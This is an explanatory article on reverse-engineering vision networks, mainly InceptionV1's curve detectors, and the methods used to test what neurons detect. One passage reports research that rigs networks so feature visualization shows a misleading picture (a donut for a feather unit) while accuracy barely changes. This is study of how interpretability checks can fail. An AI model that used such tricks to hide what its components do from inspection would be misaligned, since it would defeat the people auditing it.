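# Reverse-engineered mechanisms in vision networks: curve detectors, frequency-contrast and boundary detectors, and object segmenters

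## Vision networks, features and circuits

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Its designers choose the general layout, but the millions of numbers inside it, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until most of the labels are correct. Nobody specifies how the finished network gets from pixels to label, so the people who built it may have little idea how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover this method by finding out what individual components of the network respond to and how the weights produce those responses. Much of the detailed work on vision concerns one network, InceptionV1, which a team at OpenAI began to reverse-engineer in 2018. Distill, the online journal that published the team's articles, gives the network's size as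 around 10,000 neurons and describes the work as early-stage and exploratory.

A more familiar way to explain a classifier is the heat map, which colours the pixels of one photograph by how much each contributed to the network's answer. On a picture labelled "beagle", the ears and snout might light up. The map shows where the evidence lay in that picture but not what the network computed from those pixels, and each new photograph needs a new map. An explanation of a component, by contrast, applies to every picture, such as the claim that a neuron fires for curves of a certain orientation because of certain weights. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar distinction between attribution methods, such as heat maps, and work that analyses a network's internal representations. The second approach is more precise but narrower. Olah, Cammarata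 and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Zoom In* that a statement about a few connected neurons covers far less than one about the whole model's behaviour.

### Convolutions and receptive fields

A vision network receives a colour photograph as an array of numbers. InceptionV1 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total. Each layer turns the array it receives into a new one, and the final layer outputs 1,000 scores, one for each label.

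Most of the layers are convolutions. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small block of weights, perhaps three positions wide and three high, and as deep as the incoming array has channels (three for the raw image, many more later on). The layer lays the filter over one spot of the incoming array, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For filter *k* at position (*x*, *y*):

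$$a_k(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{i,j}\sum_{c} w_k(i,j,c)\,a'_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

Here $a'_c$ is channel *c* of the previous layer, $w_k(i,j,c)$ is the weight on that channel at offset (*i*, *j*) from the filter's centre, and $b_k$ is the bias. The layer repeats the sum at every position with the same weights, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it in the other corners too. The stride is the number of positions the filter moves at a time. Some layers use a stride of two instead of one, which halves the width and height of the output.

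A channel is the grid of outputs from one filter. In this field, "neuron", "unit" and "channel" all mean one filter together with its outputs. The layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, each with an activation at 784 positions. Names such as 3b:379 give the layer and the neuron's number.

Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. For any pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the weights form a small two-dimensional grid that a researcher can inspect. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that this grid means little until one knows what both neurons respond to.

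From mixed3a onwards, each InceptionV1 layer runs several filter sizes side by side and stacks the results. To save computation, the larger filters take only a compressed version of the previous layer as input. In mixed3b, for instance, 32 filters of size 1×1 reduce 256 incoming channels to 32, and 96 filters of size 5×5 work on those. The OpenAI team usually multiplies the two sets of weights together to get one 5×5 grid for each pair of neurons on either side of the bottleneck. This ignores the ReLU in between, and Voss and colleagues warn that multiplied-out weights can mislead where such a non-linear step matters.

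A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. It grows with depth. For a chain of *L* layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_i$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

The filters in InceptionV1's first layer are 7 pixels wide and have a stride of 2, so *r* = 7. The max-pooling layer that follows keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window, also with a stride of 2. It adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels, bringing *r* to 11. The table continues this sum to the fifth layer, following the widest branch wherever there are several. The layer sizes come from *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014).

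| Layer | Neurons | Output grid | Largest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28 × 28 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28 × 28 | 91 |

These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre reach the neuron by more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective receptive field has a roughly Gaussian profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

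### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Szegedy and colleagues built the network, which they named GoogLeNet, for the 2014 ImageNet challenge. They trained it only to classify images, using about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. For about 10% of the validation images, the correct label was not among a single copy's top five guesses. Two auxiliary classifiers, attached to middle layers during training and discarded afterwards, predicted the same 1,000 classes. Nobody gave the network outlines of objects or examples of curves, or rewarded it for finding edges, so any neurons it has for these things developed because they helped it tell one class from another.

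The five layers in the table contain 1,056 neurons. The OpenAI team sorted all of them by hand into families, which are sets of neurons in one layer that respond to variants of the same thing. They regard some families as probably real and others as convenient groupings. They studied a few neurons for months but many for only a few minutes, so the catalogue is better evidence for how features generally change from layer to layer than for the accuracy of any single entry.

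Most neurons in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors (85%, according to *Distill*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed). A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes at one orientation, and it fires where an edge or stripe in the image lines up with it. The first layers of other vision networks contain the same two kinds of neuron. Gabor filters tend to come in pairs with opposite signs, so if one fires for light on the left and dark on the right, the other fires for the reverse.

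The next layer, conv2d1, uses that pairing. Its filters are 1×1, so each can only combine channels at a single position. A "complex Gabor" neuron has positive weights to several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of a pair. It therefore fires for an edge whichever side is dark, and it tolerates small shifts in the edge's position. It resembles the complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex.

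The filters in conv2d2 are 3×3, so its neurons can respond to how features are arranged in space. About a quarter of them are line detectors, which combine edge responses in a row. Others detect tiny curves by combining edge responses whose orientation changes slightly from one position to the next. The layer also has corner detectors, one detector for very small circles, many texture detectors, and a handful of neurons that prefer one texture on one side of the receptive field and another on the other side.

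These early forms develop into full families in mixed3a, including curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which fire when fine texture lies on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. The layer also has neurons that respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so these neurons stay active only where none of those detectors fire.

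The curve detectors in mixed3b, the last of the five layers, are larger and more selective, with a preferred radius of about 60 pixels. The layer also has neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes. Object boundary detectors appear in this layer and combine several cues, including edges, colour changes and the frequency contrast from mixed3a. They largely ignore which side has the fine texture. ImageNet has over a hundred dog classes, and mixed3b accordingly has neurons for fur that parts in a certain direction and crude detectors for small heads. It also has many neurons that are hard to describe, which respond somewhat to animal parts and somewhat to many other things.

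### Vision transformers

Many newer networks contain few convolutions or none. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches. The vectors pass through a series of blocks, each containing several attention heads, which move information between patches. For every patch, a head computes how much weight to give each of the others, takes the weighted average of their contents, and adds a transformed version of that average to the patch's own vector. A small network called an MLP then processes each patch separately and adds its result as well. Because heads and MLPs only add, each patch carries a running sum from the first block to the last,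 called the residual stream. A convolutional neuron in an early layer takes input from a few dozen pixels at most, whereas an attention head in the first block can use information from anywhere in the image.

### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues set out the programme behind the InceptionV1 work in three claims, which they call "deliberately speculative". They compare these claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third turned out to be badly wrong.

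The first claim is that features are the basic units of neural networks and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. A feature here is a number computed from the input as a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Such a combination is called a direction, and in the simplest case it is one neuron alone. A feature is meaningful if it responds, even noisily, to some property of the image that a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The definition includes directions because a neuron does not always correspond to a single feature. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a later layer fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

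The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features in neighbouring layers and the weighted connections between them. The connection between two neurons is their weight, or their grid of weights in a convolutional layer. The connection between two directions *u* and *v* is $u^{\top}Wv$, where *W* is the matrix of weights from one layer to the next. Work on transformers uses the word a little differently. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes the nodes as whole attention heads and MLP blocks, connected through the residual stream. In either sense, a claim about a circuit can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

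The third claim, universality, holds that analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. In 2020 the evidence offered for it was only anecdotal. If universality were false and every network had its own features, researchers could still reverse-engineer the few networks that matter most, but little of what they learned would apply to others.

### Meaningful features or texture

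The first claim was the contested one. Standard accounts of deep learning had long described networks as hierarchies of increasingly abstract features, and several groups had reported neurons for eyes, heads or cars. But some researchers argued that networks rely mostly on texture, local structure, or patterns that people cannot see. Others held that the neurons people can interpret matter less to the network than the rest, or that their discoverers had misread them. Ordinary photographs make it hard to tell which view is right, because a neuron that responds to fur will fire for most dogs, and someone who looks only at the pictures that activate it may well mistake it for a dog detector.

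The best-known evidence that vision networks rely on texture is the cue-conflict test that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. They used image stylization to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and recorded which of the two classes people and networks named. People mostly answered by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered by texture.

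Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the hybrids strengthen texture at the expense of shape because they spread the texture over the background as well as the object. They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet50, a common convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture away. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which disrupts the overall shape, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which disrupts local shape too. With the 6×6 grid, human participants kept 76% and the same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62%, so the weakness seems to come more from training than from convolution itself.

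Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When convolutional networks could choose among all their labels, they named the shape in the original hybrids 4% of the time and the texture 21%, which suggests that the well-known preference for texture is based on images the networks mostly failed to recognise. The paper also argues that the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture. With the paper's own cleaner stimuli, the networks' averages rose to 46% for shape and 63% for texture. However, the shape and texture images came from different classes, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence of a preference either way.

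All three tests measure what the network's final answer depends on. A network could contain excellent curve detectors and still rely on texture to choose a label. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that points this way, in which deeper layers carried shape information that the classification did not consistently use. Finding out what a neuron detects requires examining the neuron itself. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues chose curves as the test case because curves are only a modest step beyond the Gabor filters that nearly everyone accepts, and because artificial curves are easy to draw.

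## How researchers test what a neuron detects

The OpenAI team separates four claims that people may have in mind when they disagree about whether a neuron detects curves. Causality means that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function, so it is not polysemantic. Family means that a group of neurons together covers curves at every orientation.

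A neuron can satisfy one claim but not another. If it fired for black curves on white paper but not for the rim of a cup, it would fail on generality. If it also fired for car bonnets, it would fail on purity. No single test covers all four claims, so researchers combine several tests.

### Optimized images

Feature visualization produces an image that makes a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. It repeats this many times while the network's weights stay fixed. With *I* for the image and *f*(*I*) for the activation, the goal and the repeated step are

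$$I^*=\arg\max_I f(I),\qquad I\leftarrow I+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(I)}{\partial I}$$

where η sets the size of the step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares this to ordinary training, except that training adjusts the weights and this procedure adjusts the input. The search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, so a very different image might excite the neuron even more.

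A neuron has an activation at every position, so researchers must choose which number to maximize. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described what became the usual method. They mostly maximized activation over the whole channel, but the same procedure works for a single position or for a class score in the last layer. For classes, they preferred the raw score to the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

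Without further constraints, the search fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron responds to strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are subtly altered images that fool classifiers. Pooling and strided convolutions contribute to the problem by leaving a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers add regularizers to steer the search towards more natural images. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, but this weakens real edges along with the noise. Others randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. A third option is a learned prior, which might restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. The results look most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come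 from the network under study and which from the generator.

In the 2017 recipe, the program adjusted the strengths of waves of different frequencies rather than adjusting pixels directly. It rescaled the waves so that all frequencies carried equal energy, and it separated colours that usually vary together. Each image took 2,560 steps. At every step, the program randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. These choices affect the finished picture, as does the neuron.

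One image may also show only one of the things a neuron responds to. To get a fuller picture, researchers optimize several images together and add a diversity term that rewards them for being different. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix *G*, which records how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds at the same places. It then penalizes images whose matrices are similar:

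$$G_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y),\qquad C=-\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_m)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_n)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_m)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_n)\rVert}$$

Here *m* and *n* index the images, and vec flattens a matrix into one long list. The program maximizes *C* together with the activation.

For neuron 143 in mixed4a, a single optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. A set of images optimized to also differ from one another included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture seemed the better description. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Optimizing for diversity is also a partial test of whether a neuron responds to only one feature, since a polysemantic neuron may yield images of unrelated things. But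 it can also add irrelevant details to the images, including eyes.

### Photographs that activate the neuron

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. These show what the neuron responds to on ordinary input, but they can't show which of several things that usually occur together, such as fur and dogs, it detects. For example, many of the photographs that most activate one of the curve detectors show clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector.

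The images that activate a neuron most strongly are also unrepresentative. A neuron might respond to curves at the top of its range and to something else at moderate levels. Researchers can check this by sampling photographs at random from every level of activation, including the negative values that the ReLU sets to zero, and sorting them by hand without seeing the activations.

How much weight to give each activation level is a matter of judgement. Weak activations are so much more common than strong ones that the strong ones make up very little of a plain count. The OpenAI team therefore also multiplies each activation by how often it occurs, which approximates how much that level contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, rare but strong responses to curves can count for more than many faint responses to other things.

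### How well people can predict a neuron

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimized images separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, people who study these images should be good at predicting the neuron's responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In their first experiment, ten participants saw images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. The images were either optimized or ordinary photographs. The participants then picked which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

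Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. Hand-picking channels that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people. With one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph.

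Participants who saw no reference images were close to chance, so optimized images do carry information. The comparison may favour photographs somewhat, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs, drawn from the extremes of the channel's range. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the causal claim more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each of two copies. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

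The study recruited 323 crowd workers. Those who had seen optimized images were right 67% of the time. Workers who had seen photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of optimized and natural images were right 66% to 67% of the time, and those who had seen no reference images were right 60% of the time. The two first authors, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowd workers. A rule that ignored the unit and chose the copy whose main object was least hidden was right 63% of the time.

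These results count against the general claim that optimized images reveal causes better than photographs, but they are weaker evidence about curve detectors. The covered square was about as wide as the receptive field of a mixed3b neuron, so it was too coarse to test whether people knew which part of a small pattern mattered. The units tested also came only from the 3×3 and pooling branches, whereas the curve detectors of mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch.

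In the third study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer and larger networks are easier to interpret. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. The models ranged in size from 6.8 million weights (InceptionV1) to 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and neither larger models nor larger datasets improved their accuracy. Optimized images were less useful than photographs for every model, partly because researchers had developed the usual settings for generating them mainly on InceptionV1.

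The first task used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimized images it came close to chance. People who can recognise the images that activate a neuron most may therefore know little about how it responds to other images. The study tested only single units, so it doesn't show whether directions that combine several neurons would be easier to predict.

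### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that feature visualization misrepresented what a unit detects. They took two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during optimization. The classifier's output blocks one of two intermediate units, so that a new unit receives the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for optimized images. The new unit therefore behaves like the feather unit on photographs, but feature visualization yields a donut. When they manipulated the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

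Their second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay at zero for natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that optimization reaches. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 gave nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

Both methods require someone who has access to the network and wants to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimized an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the layers. The network therefore processes an optimized "cat" largely differently from a photographed cat,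 even though it gives both a high cat score. The researchers optimized images only for units in the last layer, where the correct answer is known in advance. It is less clear how far the finding applies to neurons such as curve detectors, which have only a few layers before them.

The paper also proves a limit on what a maximum can reveal. If someone knows which images give a function its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, then guessing the midpoint for any other image is wrong by at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the function is known to be a neural network. But this is a worst-case result. It shows that the prediction fails for some functions, but not how often trained neurons are like that. Researchers who have the weights also know far more about an early neuron than its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature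 visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with photographs and other methods. They add that people can also manipulate the set of most activating photographs.

More recent work tries to make optimized images resemble natural ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as a way to extend feature visualization to large modern networks. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency at a value typical of photographs and optimizes only the phase, which determines where the waves line up. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect photographs that activate the neuron, record the distribution of activations these produce in a few layers, and optimize an image to match that distribution instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. For neurons in the middle of the network, they also weight each activation by its relevance to the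 neuron, which helps exclude background such as the grass behind an animal.

Görgün and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet classes. A ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 21% of the images from the 2017 recipe, 29% of those from MACO and 99.9% of those from *VITAL*, and 58 human participants also found the *VITAL* images clearer. However, a *VITAL* image has to match a set of photographs, so it is less independent of them as evidence and may reproduce their misleading correlations.

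### Whether an optimized image establishes a cause

Olah and colleagues say that feature visualization "establishes a causal link" between curves and the firing of a curve detector, because the search added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. This is slightly too strong, since the regularizers and the diversity term also shape the image. But if the resulting image shows a curve and the neuron fires, the image as a whole is certainly enough to make the neuron fire.

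The argument does not show that curves drive the neuron in ordinary photographs. The optimized donut makes the altered feather unit fire, for example, but donuts in photographs do not. Olah and colleagues consider optimized images and dataset photographs together to be strong evidence, because the photographs show what the neuron responds to in practice. But a photograph of a clock contains a curved rim, numerals and hands, and the neuron's activation alone does not show which of these caused it. Researchers can find out by drawing the curve without the clock, tracing the activation back to the earlier neurons that supplied it, or removing those neurons' contribution and checking whether the activation drops.

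### Synthetic stimuli and tuning curves

Researchers make synthetic stimuli by writing a program that draws a shape and lets them vary one property at a time. They might rotate an arc through 360 degrees while keeping its radius, colour and background fixed, and plot the neuron's activation against the angle. This plot is a tuning curve, a standard tool in visual neuroscience. A narrow peak means that the neuron is selective for orientation. If the peak stays in the same place when the colour or background changes, that supports the claim that the neuron's selectivity generalises across those changes. Researchers can also draw straight lines and sharp corners to test whether the neuron responds only to curves or to any edge at the right angle.

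Drawing the test shapes gives researchers useful control, but it limits the test to shapes they thought of, so the test cannot rule out that the neuron has a second function. A clean arc on a plain background is also unlike most photographs, so a neuron that responds strongly to it may not respond to a curved object in a photograph, such as a dog's tail in long grass.

Tuning curves can also test whether neurons form a family. Researchers take photographs that strongly activate one neuron, rotate them in small steps and record the responses of every neuron in the supposed family. If they do form a family, one neuron's response fades as the next one's rises, and the peaks together cover the full circle. However, rotating a photograph turns everything in it, so this test cannot show whether the neurons respond to the curve or to some other pattern with a direction, and the drawn shapes are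 better evidence on that question.

### Attribution and ablation

Attribution breaks a neuron's activation on one particular image down into contributions from the previous layer. The contribution of channel *c* at offset (*i*, *j*) is one term of the sum that the neuron computes before its ReLU:

$$A_k(i,j,c)=w_k(i,j,c)\,a'_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

If an earlier neuron has an activation of 3 and the weight is −0.5, its contribution is −1.5, so it inhibits the later neuron on this image. The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the later neuron's value before the ReLU. For the compressed branches of mixed3b, the sum is only approximate because it uses multiplied-out weights. Tracing contributions back through more layers involves more ReLUs, and attribution methods differ in how they handle them.

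A 5×5 filter over the 256 channels of mixed3a gives 6,400 contributions at each position, too many to read as a list. The OpenAI team turns them into a picture by optimizing an image to activate the earlier neurons in proportion to the absolute value of their contributions. On a cluttered photograph, the picture may show a faint curve that a person would miss. Unlike the contributions themselves, the picture depends on feature visualization and its regularizers.

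In ablation, researchers set an earlier neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and run the rest of the network again. Within a single convolution, setting it to zero changes the value before the ReLU by exactly the contribution already calculated by attribution, so it adds no information. Ablation is more informative over several layers, where the ReLUs make the effect hard to predict. Researchers can also ablate the curve detector itself to see whether later neurons or the class scores depend on it. They also use ablation to check whether a whole circuit accounts for a model's behaviour.

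If setting a neuron's output to zero has a small effect, that does not prove the neuron is unimportant, because another neuron may carry the same information. A large effect can also be misleading if the later layers rarely receive a zero from that neuron in that situation. Covering part of a photograph has a similar problem, because the patch adds its own edges.

### Reading and rebuilding the weights

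All of these tests only sample a neuron's behaviour. Its weights determine its response to every possible image. To read them, researchers identify the neurons in the previous layer and examine the grid of weights from each one. They can then predict how the neuron will respond to stimuli they have not tried.

The weights are especially useful for testing purity, since a substantial second function would need strong positive weights from features unrelated to curves. Olah and colleagues found no sign of one in the curve detectors' weights. However, they could not explain many of the smaller weights, and they accept that the neurons may occasionally fire for something else. They also found that the curve detectors feed into later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which would be expected to use information about curves.

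Reading weights becomes much harder when neurons are polysemantic. If two connected neurons each respond to five different features, their connection stands for 25 possible relationships between features, which researchers cannot consider separately.

A researcher can also try to rebuild the neuron by setting every weight by hand according to the proposed explanation, without copying the trained values. If the rebuilt neuron responds much like the original, the explanation is detailed enough to reproduce its behavior, unlike most verbal descriptions of neurons. A member of the OpenAI team did this for the curve detectors. A close match shows that the proposed method can detect curves, but different sets of weights can produce similar responses on the images tested. Researchers therefore need to examine the trained network's own weights to determine whether it uses the same method.

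## What curve detectors respond to

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that the OpenAI team classifies as curve detectors. Each fires most strongly for arcs at one orientation and less strongly as the arc rotates away from that orientation. Its receptive field covers only about a quarter of a circle with the preferred radius of 60 pixels. A neuron that fires for the top rim of a plate therefore does not fire for the bottom rim, which activates another curve detector.

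Olah and colleagues count a neuron as a curve detector only if the curve itself is the feature it detects. They exclude the many neurons that use curves to find a larger shape, such as a circle, spiral or hourglass, as well as neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners.

Optimized images for the ten neurons always show curves, even when a diversity term pushes the images to differ. This is good evidence that the neurons are not polysemantic. The team also studied photographs from across the neurons' full range of activation. Part of this work was manual, so they focused on one neuron, 3b:379, but they expect the main findings to hold for the other nine.

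### Neuron 3b:379 on photographs

The neuron 3b:379 has an average pre-ReLU value of about −200 on crops of ImageNet photographs the size of its receptive field, and it fires on about 11% of them. Above zero, the frequency of activations falls exponentially as their strength increases, so strong responses are very rare. This is expected if the neuron detects curves, since few patches of a photograph contain a clean arc at one particular angle.

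The team drew crops at random from every part of this range. The strongest activations came from curves much like the one in the optimized image. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines and crops without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative activations came from curves rotated further than that, so these curves suppress the neuron more than the absence of a curve does.

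To put numbers on this pattern, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 crops by hand. He took a fixed number at random from each band of activation 100 units wide and used four groups:

- **Curve:** an arc at about the preferred orientation that crosses most of the crop.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar arc with at least one clear defect, such as a corner that interrupts it.
- **Opposing curve:** an arc more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.
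- **Unrelated:** no curve.

Activation clearly separated the groups, and at high activations the neuron was very selective for curves. But many crops in the "unrelated" group also made it fire. When the team traced the activation back to layer 3a and visualized the contributions, many of these crops turned out to contain faint curves. After looking at hundreds of arcs, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The team suggests that in these cases the neuron is better than a person at finding curves.

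That may be right, but the evidence for it is not independent. The picture combines the preferred patterns of earlier neurons, many of which detect small curves and lines, so it could make a few stray edge fragments look more like an arc than they are. One person also did all the labelling, so there is no way to estimate how often a second person would have disagreed.

### How much the weak responses count

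Whether the labels suggest that 3b:379 is a curve detector depends heavily on how one adds them up. A plain count could reasonably raise doubts, because most of the crops labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

The picture changes when the team weights each activation level by its size. If *p*(*a*) is the probability density of activation *a*, the neuron's expected, or average, activation is

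$$E[a]=\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da$$

and each level contributes *a* × *p*(*a*) to it. Take an invented neuron that receives 1,000 crops. It stays at zero for 890 of them, reaches 100 for another 100, and reaches 1,000 for the last 10. The strong responses make up only 1% of the crops, but they contribute 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 to a total of 20,000, or half the neuron's output. Suppose all 10 of those crops contain curves, and so do 20 of the 100 weak ones. Curves then account for 30 of the 110 crops that make the neuron fire, or 27%, but for 12,000 of the 20,000 units of activation, or 60%.

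For the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves together contribute 55% of the expected activation. The team attributes the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. A weak response to some other pattern, which the labels alone cannot rule out, would produce the same figure.

Researchers often evaluate a detector with a precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of its detections that are correct and recall is the share of real cases it finds. The team did not publish one because labelling errors would dominate the recall. Suppose that among a million crops, 1,000 contain real curves and the neuron fires strongly for all of them, while it stays silent for 890,000 others. If the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of those 890,000, that adds 8,900 curves that the neuron seems to have missed. Its measured recall would be about 10%, although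 it found every real curve.

Weighting activations by size assumes that their importance to the rest of the network is proportional to their size. The team thinks this may understate the importance of strong responses, since max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each window. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found evidence to the contrary. They set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. In the early layers, the 2% of images with the highest activations accounted for only about 3% to 4% of a channel's total effect. Across all layers, they accounted for 10%.

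This makes it harder to dismiss the weak responses of 3b:379, but the two measures are not directly comparable. Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images by a channel's average activation over all positions. An image with one perfect arc on a blank background could rank low even though the neuron fires strongly at one position. They also studied a different network and did not single out curve detectors.

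### Rotated photographs and drawn arcs

As a photograph that strongly activates one of the ten neurons rotates, that neuron stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. Each neuron's response, plotted against the angle, forms a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. The bumps are spaced unevenly around the full circle, with gaps at some orientations.

The team also drew arcs from scratch, varying their orientation and curvature separately. The arcs that activated the neuron most strongly raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average, and they resembled the neuron's optimized image in orientation and curvature. These drawings are much better evidence than photographs of clocks that the curve itself drives the neuron.

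The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changing the colour of the shapes or filling them in had little effect. However, curve detectors respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve have different colours. This preference shows in the optimized images as bright, contrasting colours on either side of the arc.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the test with drawn curves. Gorton first corrected small errors in one normalization step of a popular software library's copy of the network, because they changed its behaviour significantly. Gorton then tested both the known neurons and features found in the same layer by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Some of these features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled gaps between them.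 The match supports the team's classification, although both studies examined the same trained network.

### Small changes with large effects

In a heat map of the responses to drawn arcs, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other, the active region is roughly a triangle. Nearly straight arcs excite the neuron only within a narrow range of orientations, while tightly curved arcs excite it within a broad range, because a tight arc covers more orientations in the same length. The extremes are a circle, which contains every curve orientation, and a straight line, which contains none.

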